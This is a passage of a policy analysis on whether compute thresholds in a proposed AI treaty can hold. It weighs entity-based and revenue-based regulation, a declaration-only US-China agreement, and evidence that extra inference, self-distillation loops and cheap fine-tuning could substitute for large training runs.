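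Ball thought two newer methods would weaken thresholds even further. One was the extra reasoning time that OpenAI's o1 models used. California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably have missed both o1-preview and o1-mini. The other was decentralized training, in which a developer spreads one run across several data centres. Proposed rules would have made data centres check the identity of customers who used enough computation to train a large model. Ball pointed out that an evader could look up the threshold in such a rule and keep the computation at each site below it, and that three or four sites might be enough. He admitted that nobody knew how far developers could take this, because signals take time to travel between sites. But large companies, startups, universities and Chinese developers short of chips all had reasons to make it work.

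Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list further questions that a counting rule would have to answer. One is whether repeated computation counts twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a checkpoint. Another is whether all the computation used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. The hardest question concerns AI research done by AI. A company might train a model above the threshold, use it to discover a better architecture, and then train a successor that stays below the threshold. It is unclear whether the successor should count as over the line, or whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different legislatures to answer such questions differently, and developers to design their training around the answers.

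Some of these objections matter less for a ban. A fixed threshold reaches more firms as chips get cheaper, but anyone who thinks a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous will want to stop small firms from training one too. Decentralized training makes a run harder to find, but a limit on the run's total computation applies wherever the chips are. Drafters could also settle doubtful cases by counting the computation, though this would prevent some useful work.

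The architecture example is harder, because there is no sensible way to count a discovery in operations, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against a treaty that relies on computation alone and has to last for many years.

### Duties that attach to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define the law's scope by company. Their sample text covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computation, or combine tests. A law could also cover any company that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and impose duties on all of that company's work.

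Some proponents of covering developers compare AI companies to banks. Many banking rules depend on the size and character of the institution, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time, by contrast, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI companies, like banks, face some dangers that have little to do with any one product. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

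A covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it was training, storing or using. It might also have to disclose major decisions likely to raise capability substantially, whether that meant training a new model, modifying an old one or building an existing model into a new system. If the company improved a model through eleven separate week-long runs, nobody would need to decide whether they legally counted as one run. The company would have the same duty to report an improvement from distillation or a better scaffold.

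Someone still has to judge which gains are "major" or "substantial", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new capabilities would remain difficult. But if a company wrongly decides a gain is minor and leaves it out of a report, it can correct the report. Under a ban, the same mistake could mean that a forbidden model exists.

A company that spends $3 billion a year might try to avoid the duties by giving four subsidiaries $750 million each, so that none would reach the $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This is convincing within one country. Under a treaty, the subsidiaries might be in four countries, and their governments would have to share company records before anyone could add up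 the spending.

The lightest duty would only require companies to disclose information. Stricter rules might require them to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to hire independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, in which each plant needs a licence and faces continuous inspection. A licensing body could stop a project without the treaty defining forbidden runs in advance, but it would need its own grounds for refusing, and rival governments would have to trust its judgement.

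### Revenue tests in current law

California's SB 53 already includes a test of company size. Most of its reporting duties apply only to developers that meet the law's threshold of 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each must publish a safety plan that covers the whole company. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters raised the revenue threshold during its passage and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns.

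Built In's *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* objects that smaller companies can increasingly afford frontier-level computation and would escape oversight. They would not escape it entirely, because smaller developers above SB 53's compute threshold still have to publish basic information about their models. But a company below the threshold has none of these duties, however high its revenue. SB 53 therefore depends on the kind of compute count that Ball expects to fail, and uses revenue mainly to reduce the duties of small firms.

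A federal bill called FRONTIER, which has not become law, would add a spending test. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill, says that it defines a "large" developer as one with at least $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Such a developer would have to register, publish a safety framework and commission an independent audit every year. The spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and the three-year window makes it harder to avoid the test by shifting spending between years. But a well-funded laboratory with no products might never earn $50 million, in which case it would not count as a large developer.

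Ball's own draft federal statute includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year and added up across companies under common control. Counting users could suit a law about widely used products, but it would be a poor test for a treaty because a developer could build a very powerful system and use it only internally.

Another option is an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one. Such a body might update its rules faster than a legislature could, though critics fear the industry would control it.

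None of these American measures comes close to a prohibition, and voluntary promises have not made up for the lack of one. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments in the past two years.

### What a spending test misses

The small firm in the earlier example used 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one in 16 hours. The $1 billion trigger is 2,000 times that amount. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, costs about $700,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler used, so a company could do more than 1,400 such runs in a year before its rental bill alone reached $1 billion. A trigger low enough to catch one such run would cover many ordinary businesses, which would defeat the purpose of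 concentrating on a few large companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be too narrow if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models might then become necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. Even then, they would keep special duties for the largest companies, because the most advanced systems would still bring new risks.

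The EU's rules offer a partial remedy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that they let regulators directly designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. But regulators can only designate a model they know about, and a small team working from downloaded parameters may not have told anyone about its model.

A spending test also stops corresponding to a fixed level of capability as costs fall. If the cost of reaching a given level fell threefold a year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. This is a serious problem for a treaty meant to stop anyone from reaching that level, but it matters little for a law meant to monitor whichever companies are in the lead, since they will probably still spend the most.

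### Ball's views since 2025

Ball has become more concerned about catastrophic risk but remains wary of state control. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, from about May 2026, he wrote that such risks often need deliberate regulation because markets handle them badly. He also warned against overreacting to Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. He argued that governments sometimes keep such flaws secret to exploit them, so giving governments more control over the model could make software less secure.

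He joined OpenAI on 6 July to lead a team on frontier AI policy, as he announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. In September he called for an end to the AI "race" and for international coordination. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that experts cannot, or soon won't be able to, guarantee that frontier systems will behave safely.

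In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball suggested that people should stop creating the kinds of AI system that could cause serious problems, according to a critical account in The Harvard Salient, *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because a ban might drive development underground, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade, a comparison he had also made in 2024. OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own. He therefore still doubts thresholds, although his view of how urgent the problem is has changed considerably.

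### Declaring large runs without limiting them

In *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), published in August, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a form of international coordination that would not limit capability. The example is an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would require advance declaration of any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. An undeclared or unmonitored run above that amount would be illegal, but a declared and monitored run could be any size.

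National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two countries would compare a narrow set of these records with chip inventories and other evidence. If they didn't match, the secretariat could ask for controlled access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

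The MIRI draft also requires developers to declare large runs, but it lets inspectors refuse permission. The hypothetical model described earlier, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, would be illegal under that draft. Under Daley's agreement, the model's developer would only have to declare the run and accept monitoring.

An unclear definition does less harm under an agreement that requires notice, because a developer who is unsure whether a run counts can declare it. The parties could therefore set the threshold low and define a run broadly. But a developer who wanted to hide something could still split up its training or rely on inference. Daley describes training computation as a warning sign that inspectors can feasibly monitor for now, and doesn't claim that it will remain a good measure.

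Daley thinks both governments might want this bargain under three conditions. Both must expect AI development to continue. Neither can expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. And each must stand to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise than it would gain by hiding a run.

Some invented numbers show how these conditions work together. Suppose that, without an agreement, the country that gets ahead in secret gains 10 and the country it surprises loses 15. With advance notice, neither gains nor loses anything. A country that puts its own chance of getting ahead at *p* can expect this result from secrecy:

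10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 15

The result is positive only if *p* is above 60 per cent, so both countries should prefer notice as long as neither thinks its chance of getting ahead is higher than that. But if a lead were permanent, so that the winner gained 100 and the loser lost 100, any country that thought it had a better than even chance would prefer secrecy. At least one of them probably would think so, and if both were overconfident, both would refuse to give notice.

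Daley makes the same point without numbers. If a large lead would be decisive, the country behind might welcome notice, but the leader would have little reason to take part. He assumes, without arguing for it, that there is room for a bargain. Exame reports that President Trump's stated priority is to keep America's advantage over China, which suggests that at least one government may not see the race the way the agreement requires.

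### The reply from supporters of a prohibition

A supporter of prohibition could agree with most of this and still object that notice doesn't stop a race. If China declared a run ten times larger than any before it, the United States would learn of it in time to start one of its own. Warning helps a government that fears being surprised by a rival, but Miotti and MIRI fear that a superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it. Daley's agreement gives a government that receives a declaration no right to stop the run, and Daley himself calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap".

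Notice also has to arrive early, because, as Daley points out, inspectors who discover a secret run only after someone has trained and copied the model can report it but can't warn anyone in time. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access. A prohibition would need the same monitoring and procedures, so its supporters could accept notice as a first stage, although governments might never go on to a ban.

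Tests based on the developer leave a different gap, because they could miss a government project with no revenue, no users and a secret budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote about businesses under domestic law, where the state is the regulator and not the main party suspected of breaking the rules. A treaty would have to cover a defence ministry that trained models in its own data centres, and one that paid several companies to do parts of the work. Spending would be a poor test for such projects, since rival governments couldn't check the accounts and might disagree about which costs to count as AI spending.

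The treaty could instead cover any government body that controls more than a certain number of chips, or any run above a certain size. A chip threshold would require counting the chips inside military sites, and a run threshold would bring back the problem of defining a run. Daley's agreement suits state projects better than a revenue test does, because its duties depend on the chips, not the owner's legal form. But the two governments would have to include their military chips, and monitoring those chips could reveal how quickly each country could expand its military use of AI.

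## How far extra inference can replace training

Under the MIRI draft, someone who runs a lawful model a thousand times longer on each problem breaks none of the three compute limits. This matters only if the extra inference can do what would otherwise need a larger training run. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has given two separate reasons to think it might.

### Ord's first argument: running a model for longer

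*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites evidence that ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Users can also choose how much inference to use on each task, so someone with a model trained below a legal threshold could use 10,000 or 100,000 times the usual amount on the few tasks they care about most. On those tasks, the model might perform like one trained far above the threshold.

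Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like a 10^27 FLOP model by using 10,000 times more inference. He estimates that each tenfold increase in inference can replace a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. Four such increases would replace an 81- to 10,000-fold increase, a range that includes the 1,000-fold increase in his example. But this assumes that the fourth increase helps as much as the first. Ord notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that developers need substantial research to get past a plateau. Developers are doing that research. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

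Ord was more alarmed in February 2025. In an earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance through training thresholds, and he offered a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference counts as 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training. By October he had dropped the formula and wrote that inference could "potentially undermine" such rules. He added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models trained with more computation also gain from inference, and the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of computation.

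That addition is more reassuring about domestic law than about a ban. A ban fails if any model below the line reaches the dangerous level, even if a larger model would do better.

### What the exchange would cost

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated the exchange rate between training and inference compute two years before Ord's work. It studied five techniques, including repeated sampling and tree search, and found that the rate depends on the task.

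Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's Strict Threshold. Generating a 1,000-token answer with it takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The table applies Villalobos and Atkinson's rates to that model, using Heim and Koessler's rental price (about 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP) and the speed assumed earlier for 16 H100s.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training it could match | Cost of one answer | Time on 16 H100s |
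|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | 10^25 FLOP | 0.14 to 1.4 cents | 0.1 to 1.3 seconds |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier ones | 100 to 1,000 times | 10^26 FLOP | 1.4 to 14 cents | 1.3 to 13 seconds |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP | $14 to $140 | 21 minutes to 3.5 hours |

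The real costs would be several times higher, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. But at the same price, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs $70 million. In the middle row, a developer would have to answer at least 500 million questions before the larger training run became cheaper, and in the last row about 50 million. A ceiling on training therefore makes it expensive to offer high capability to the public, but hardly affects someone with an undeclared cluster and a few hundred important problems to solve.

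The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen extra inference replace that much training only in coding and formal mathematics, and they extrapolated over twice the range of their data. On an easier mathematics test, the gains from extra attempts eventually stopped. Where answers are hard to check, they expected combinations of techniques to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* repeats the general point and puts the workable span at "often a few orders of magnitude".

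The estimates also describe the models of 2023, most of which answered immediately. Reasoning models already get some of the gains from extra inference. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of these two open models writes over 20,000 tokens of reasoning on an average problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Its published score therefore already includes about 20 times the inference of a 1,000-token answer, and adding the table's full gains to that score would count some of them twice.

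### The August 2026 analysis

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's arguments against public data during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team. The data combine test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training computation. The four tests are GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

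In every half-year period with enough data, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and, on most tests, peaked at a higher number of tokens. When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training computation instead, those trained with more computation scored higher at any given number of tokens.

The headline result is that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. It comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent and models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. But those token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, rather than the factor of 25 that 1.4 orders would imply.

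Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two, so the comparison still holds, but the error changes what the result implies for Ord's example. At 1.4, replacing three orders of magnitude of training would take about 16,000 times more inference. At 1.16, it would take about 3,000 times more, and Ord's 10,000 would be more than enough. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the exchange rate and the plateaus together "slightly undermine" Ord's worry, but only the plateaus do so, because Ord would be right if the corrected rate held for all three orders of magnitude.

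The rate is approximate. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude in training computation, so the groups could be 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude apart, which would put the rate between 0.8 and 2.3. Ruiloba Portilla measures inference in tokens, whereas Villalobos and Atkinson measure it in operations. A model trained with a tenth of the computation usually has about a third as many parameters, so 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations.

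The plateaus are harder to interpret because the ten best models in one band aren't the ten best in the next. A lower average among the models that write the most may mean only that some inefficient models write a lot, so it doesn't show that a good model would stop improving if it wrote more. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are sparse, that most of the tests have answers a program can check, and that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with selection of the best answer, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings.

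### Which tasks allow the exchange

Ruiloba Portilla also compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which came out on the same day and can reason at low, medium or high effort. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.49 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model (20b) and 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger one (120b). The MIRI draft would therefore allow a developer to train the smaller model, if its post-training stayed under the separate cap, but not the larger one.

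On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In the summary, Ruiloba Portilla infers that small models benefit more on easier tasks and large models on harder ones. But in the conclusions, Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference "substitutes for training compute most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks", where small models struggle. This conflicts with the summary. Substitution means that a small model catches up by using more inference, so substitution should work worst where small models struggle.

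OpenAI's own scores, in per cent, allow a more direct check. The models had no tools except on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software.

| Test | 20b, low effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort | 120b, medium effort | 120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
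| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 26.9 | 30.0 |

In mathematics and software repair, the smaller model at high effort outscores the larger one at medium effort and nearly matches the larger one at high effort. On GPQA Diamond, high effort makes up for only part of the ninefold difference in training. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, even the smaller model's best score (12.9, at medium effort) is far below the larger one's 22.8 at low effort. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's lag on knowledge-heavy questions to its size, and Villalobos and Atkinson had already excluded tasks that depend on specific facts.

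A task's difficulty is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether extra inference will help. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), high effort raised the same small model's accuracy from 53.8 to 69.2 per cent on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but didn't help on the easiest third. In *MemoReason* (2026), which tests reasoning about supplied texts, the model's accuracy rose from low to medium effort, then fell by about 1.6 percentage points at high effort. Extra inference seems to help most when a model has the knowledge for a task but often makes mistakes while working through it.

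AI research needs both long reasoning and specialised knowledge, and parts of it, such as making a program run faster, are easy to check. So the drafters of a treaty meant to prevent automated AI research can't assume that the HealthBench pattern applies.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi makes the much stronger claim that models below the thresholds can match the frontier when they reason for longer. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. This is weak evidence that inference replaced training, because DeepSeek gave R1 extensive reinforcement learning and OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train o1. R1 would also be over MIRI's ceiling.

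### Where the gains stop

The plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data come from tests at ordinary token budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute tested much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave up to 12 models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks, mostly 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. The researchers let models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space and submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct.

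Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work kept rising well beyond the usual inference budgets, while other benchmarks showed weaker gains. At least some of the plateaus in public data therefore result from how people run the tests. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues describe their methods as deliberately simple and treat the results as a lower bound.

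*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, for up to 100 million tokens each. It scored them with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The baseline was to start afresh many times and keep the best result. If two equally skilled rivals make *n* and *m* independent attempts, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first rival wins are *n* to *m*. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points.

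At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase, but at the largest budgets all of them gained less. They were still improving at 100 million tokens, but more slowly than if they had repeatedly started over. The best human contestants improved faster as they learned about a problem, and overtook the agents within days. An Elo gain also doesn't show how much better one result is than another, only that it is better. A system could therefore gain 400 points with every tenfold increase and never reach the standard that some dangerous task requires.

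On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a result 264 points better than one long session. Running separate sessions would therefore often get more out of a lawful model, and those sessions could run on separate small clusters.

This evidence doesn't show whether a 10^24 FLOP ceiling leaves enough margin, because nobody has published the experiment needed to test it. That experiment would involve training models with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP on the same data with the same methods, then running the smallest with up to a million times its usual inference on realistic AI research tasks. If the smallest model's scores levelled off below those of the 10^25 FLOP model, Ord's first argument would be a minor problem for the treaty. If they reached those of the 10^26 FLOP model, the ceiling would have to be about a hundred times lower to prevent the same abilities,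 or the treaty would have to limit inference as well.

### Ord's second argument: feeding the results back into training

Inference could also make models permanently better through iterated distillation and amplification. A developer gives a model extra inference so that it produces better answers, then trains a successor to give answers of that quality without the extra inference. The developer then gives the successor extra inference too, and uses its even better answers to train the next model.

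Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. It started from a network with random parameters, which suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and the two together played better than the network alone. After every 25,000 games the system played against itself, further training brought the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search had chosen. Ord calculates that this happened about 1,160 times in 40 days. By the end, the system's Elo rating with search was 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. The final network without search was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional, so it had learned only part of what the search added.

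If the loop worked for language models, small training runs could produce a large gain in capability. In a hypothetical case, each round trains the 100-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of its best answers, and the model generates 100 tokens for each one the developer keeps. Training then takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP a round, which is well under the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, and 33 rounds fit within the draft's post-training cap. Generating the answers takes another 10^23 FLOP a round, but the draft leaves unclear whether generation counts. Generation for all 33 rounds would cost about $2.3 million. Each round of it would take 16 H100s about 73 days, so the developer would need a large cluster, but inspectors there would see a model answering questions.

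Ord doubts that the loop will work so smoothly. Progress might stop after a few rounds, or each successor might have to be larger than the last. The loop might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner. In October, though not in February, he also cautioned that no laboratory had visibly made the method work for language models.

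### Cheaper inference is not evidence of a loop

Ruiloba Portilla considers this argument harder to dismiss than the first, because the conditions for the loop are in place. One condition is cheap inference. The cost of running a model of a given standard through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though that figure is unstable. A weighted average gives about 32,000, or 27 without one outlying group. Capacity is growing too. A November entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while chip computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

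The other condition is the trend towards smaller models trained on more text. The standard recipe, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, gets the best result from a training budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size relative to this recipe falls by about half every 15 months. Smaller models need less computation to produce synthetic data, but developers would build them anyway. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) describes a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects customers to use 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer would save the developer 17 per cent of the total computation.

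Repeated sampling gives developers another reason to make models smaller. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted scaling laws to 106 models and found that a developer who plans to sample many answers should train a much smaller model on much more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling laws. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes that someone can recognise the right one.

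That result strengthens Ord's first argument rather than his second. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could replace the 100-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion-parameter one trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, and run more than three attempts with the inference compute the larger model uses for one.

### Evidence on self-generated data

Direct evidence is scarce. In one experiment, *$\pi^2$* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long texts, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the model's own outputs. At low reasoning effort, the model improved about as much as it did with the paper's main training data, but that gain did not appear at high effort. We would expect this if a model can learn to reach its existing best answers with less reasoning but can't easily improve on them. For repeated self-training to keep producing gains, the high-effort score has to rise, because those answers train the next model.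 However, the experiment covered only a single round of fine-tuning on one small model.

In a broader version of the loop, AI agents train other models. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that giving such agents more tokens helped on easy mathematics and programming tests, mostly in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, when success required a strategy the agent hadn't started with, extra tokens produced "more refinement, not better decisions." In *PostTrainBench* (2026), more reasoning effort made one of OpenAI's coding models worse at training other models but made a later one better, so the limit may not last.

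To settle the second argument, a developer would have to keep a model the same size and train it for ten or more rounds only on answers it had generated and selected itself, without help from a stronger model. After each round, the developer would test the model with extra inference on tasks that no program can grade. If the score stopped rising after two or three rounds, the training would do little more than let the model use its existing abilities with less computation. If the score rose steadily, no fixed ceiling on training computation would limit capability for long.

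Laboratories may already have tried this privately. Ord points out that they could make their internal models much more intelligent without anyone outside knowing, and he wants them to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

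## How much fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning add to existing models

Post-training can help a weak model catch up with the best existing models, or it can improve the best model further. The treaty debate often fails to distinguish between these. When developers can catch up cheaply, abilities that somebody already has spread to more models, which matters most if the treaty leaves powerful models in use. Cheap improvements to the best models would defeat the treaty even if only one laboratory could make them. There is strong evidence that catching up is cheap, but the evidence on going further is disputed.

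### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

In early 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how little training a student model may need. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 hard questions with step-by-step solutions written by one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. After training, they could also make the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

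| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The model solved 8 before training, 15 after it, and 17 (57 per cent) with longer reasoning. That nearly matched its teacher, which solved 18, but was still behind the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, which scored 74.4 per cent in the same comparison.

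Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves undeclared. In those 6.9 chip-hours, the chips could perform at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations at full 16-bit speed, or about 1.2 × 10^19 if they did useful work half the time. The Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP is about 800 times the lower figure. Someone with such a cluster could repeat the run nearly 400 times in a week.

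Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so little training was enough because the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and fine-tuning only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion about the same model. Two results support this explanation. Only 53.6 per cent of the teacher's solutions were correct, so the student can't have gained mainly by learning right answers. And when the team trained on all 59,000 examples it had collected, using 394 chip-hours instead of 7, the model solved only one more AIME problem. But the choice of examples mattered a lot, since training on 1,000 random ones gave a score of only 36.7 per cent.

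The Chinese company DeepSeek used far more data. It fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The table compares three of the fine-tuned models with R1 and with GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
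| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter student from a model in the same family as the one used in *s1*, which scored 26.7 per cent on AIME before training. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the examples. If the examples averaged 8,800 tokens, about the length of R1's output on a set of competition problems, three passes would take 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That would put the run below the Monitored Threshold, and it would take about six days on 16 H100s running at half their 16-bit speed.

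The larger of these two runs used about 4 per cent of the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training, and the smaller used about 0.01 per cent, so the cap does almost nothing to stop people from copying a stronger model's reasoning.

### What the students didn't learn

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but much lower on science and programming. Its GPQA score of 33.8 per cent isn't far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on a four-option test. A student can apparently learn a style of reasoning from a modest number of examples, but not a larger model's stored knowledge. The gaps narrow as the student grows, so a developer who wants a broadly capable copy needs to start with a fairly large model.

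The gains from reinforcement learning can also be narrow. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model behind its general-purpose model V3. R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 39.2 for V3, which had ordinary post-training. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, R1-Zero scored 43.2 and V3 scored 42.0. On another test of editing code, R1-Zero scored 12.2 and V3 scored 49.6. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check, and the model had become worse at following instructions. Further training corrected much of this in R1.

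According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the accepted view at the end of 2024 was that fine-tuning can greatly improve narrow skills but usually does little for general ability. These results fit that view reasonably well. They are less reassuring for a treaty aimed at automated AI research, which is a fairly narrow skill and, as noted earlier, partly easy to check.

Training a model to imitate demonstrations can also take abilities away. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 expert demonstrations of how to search for answers. On questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, the model gained the ability to solve three problems out of 100 but lost the ability to solve seven others. The demonstrations came from a dataset's annotations, not a frontier model,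 so a better teacher might have done less damage.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning on the same model

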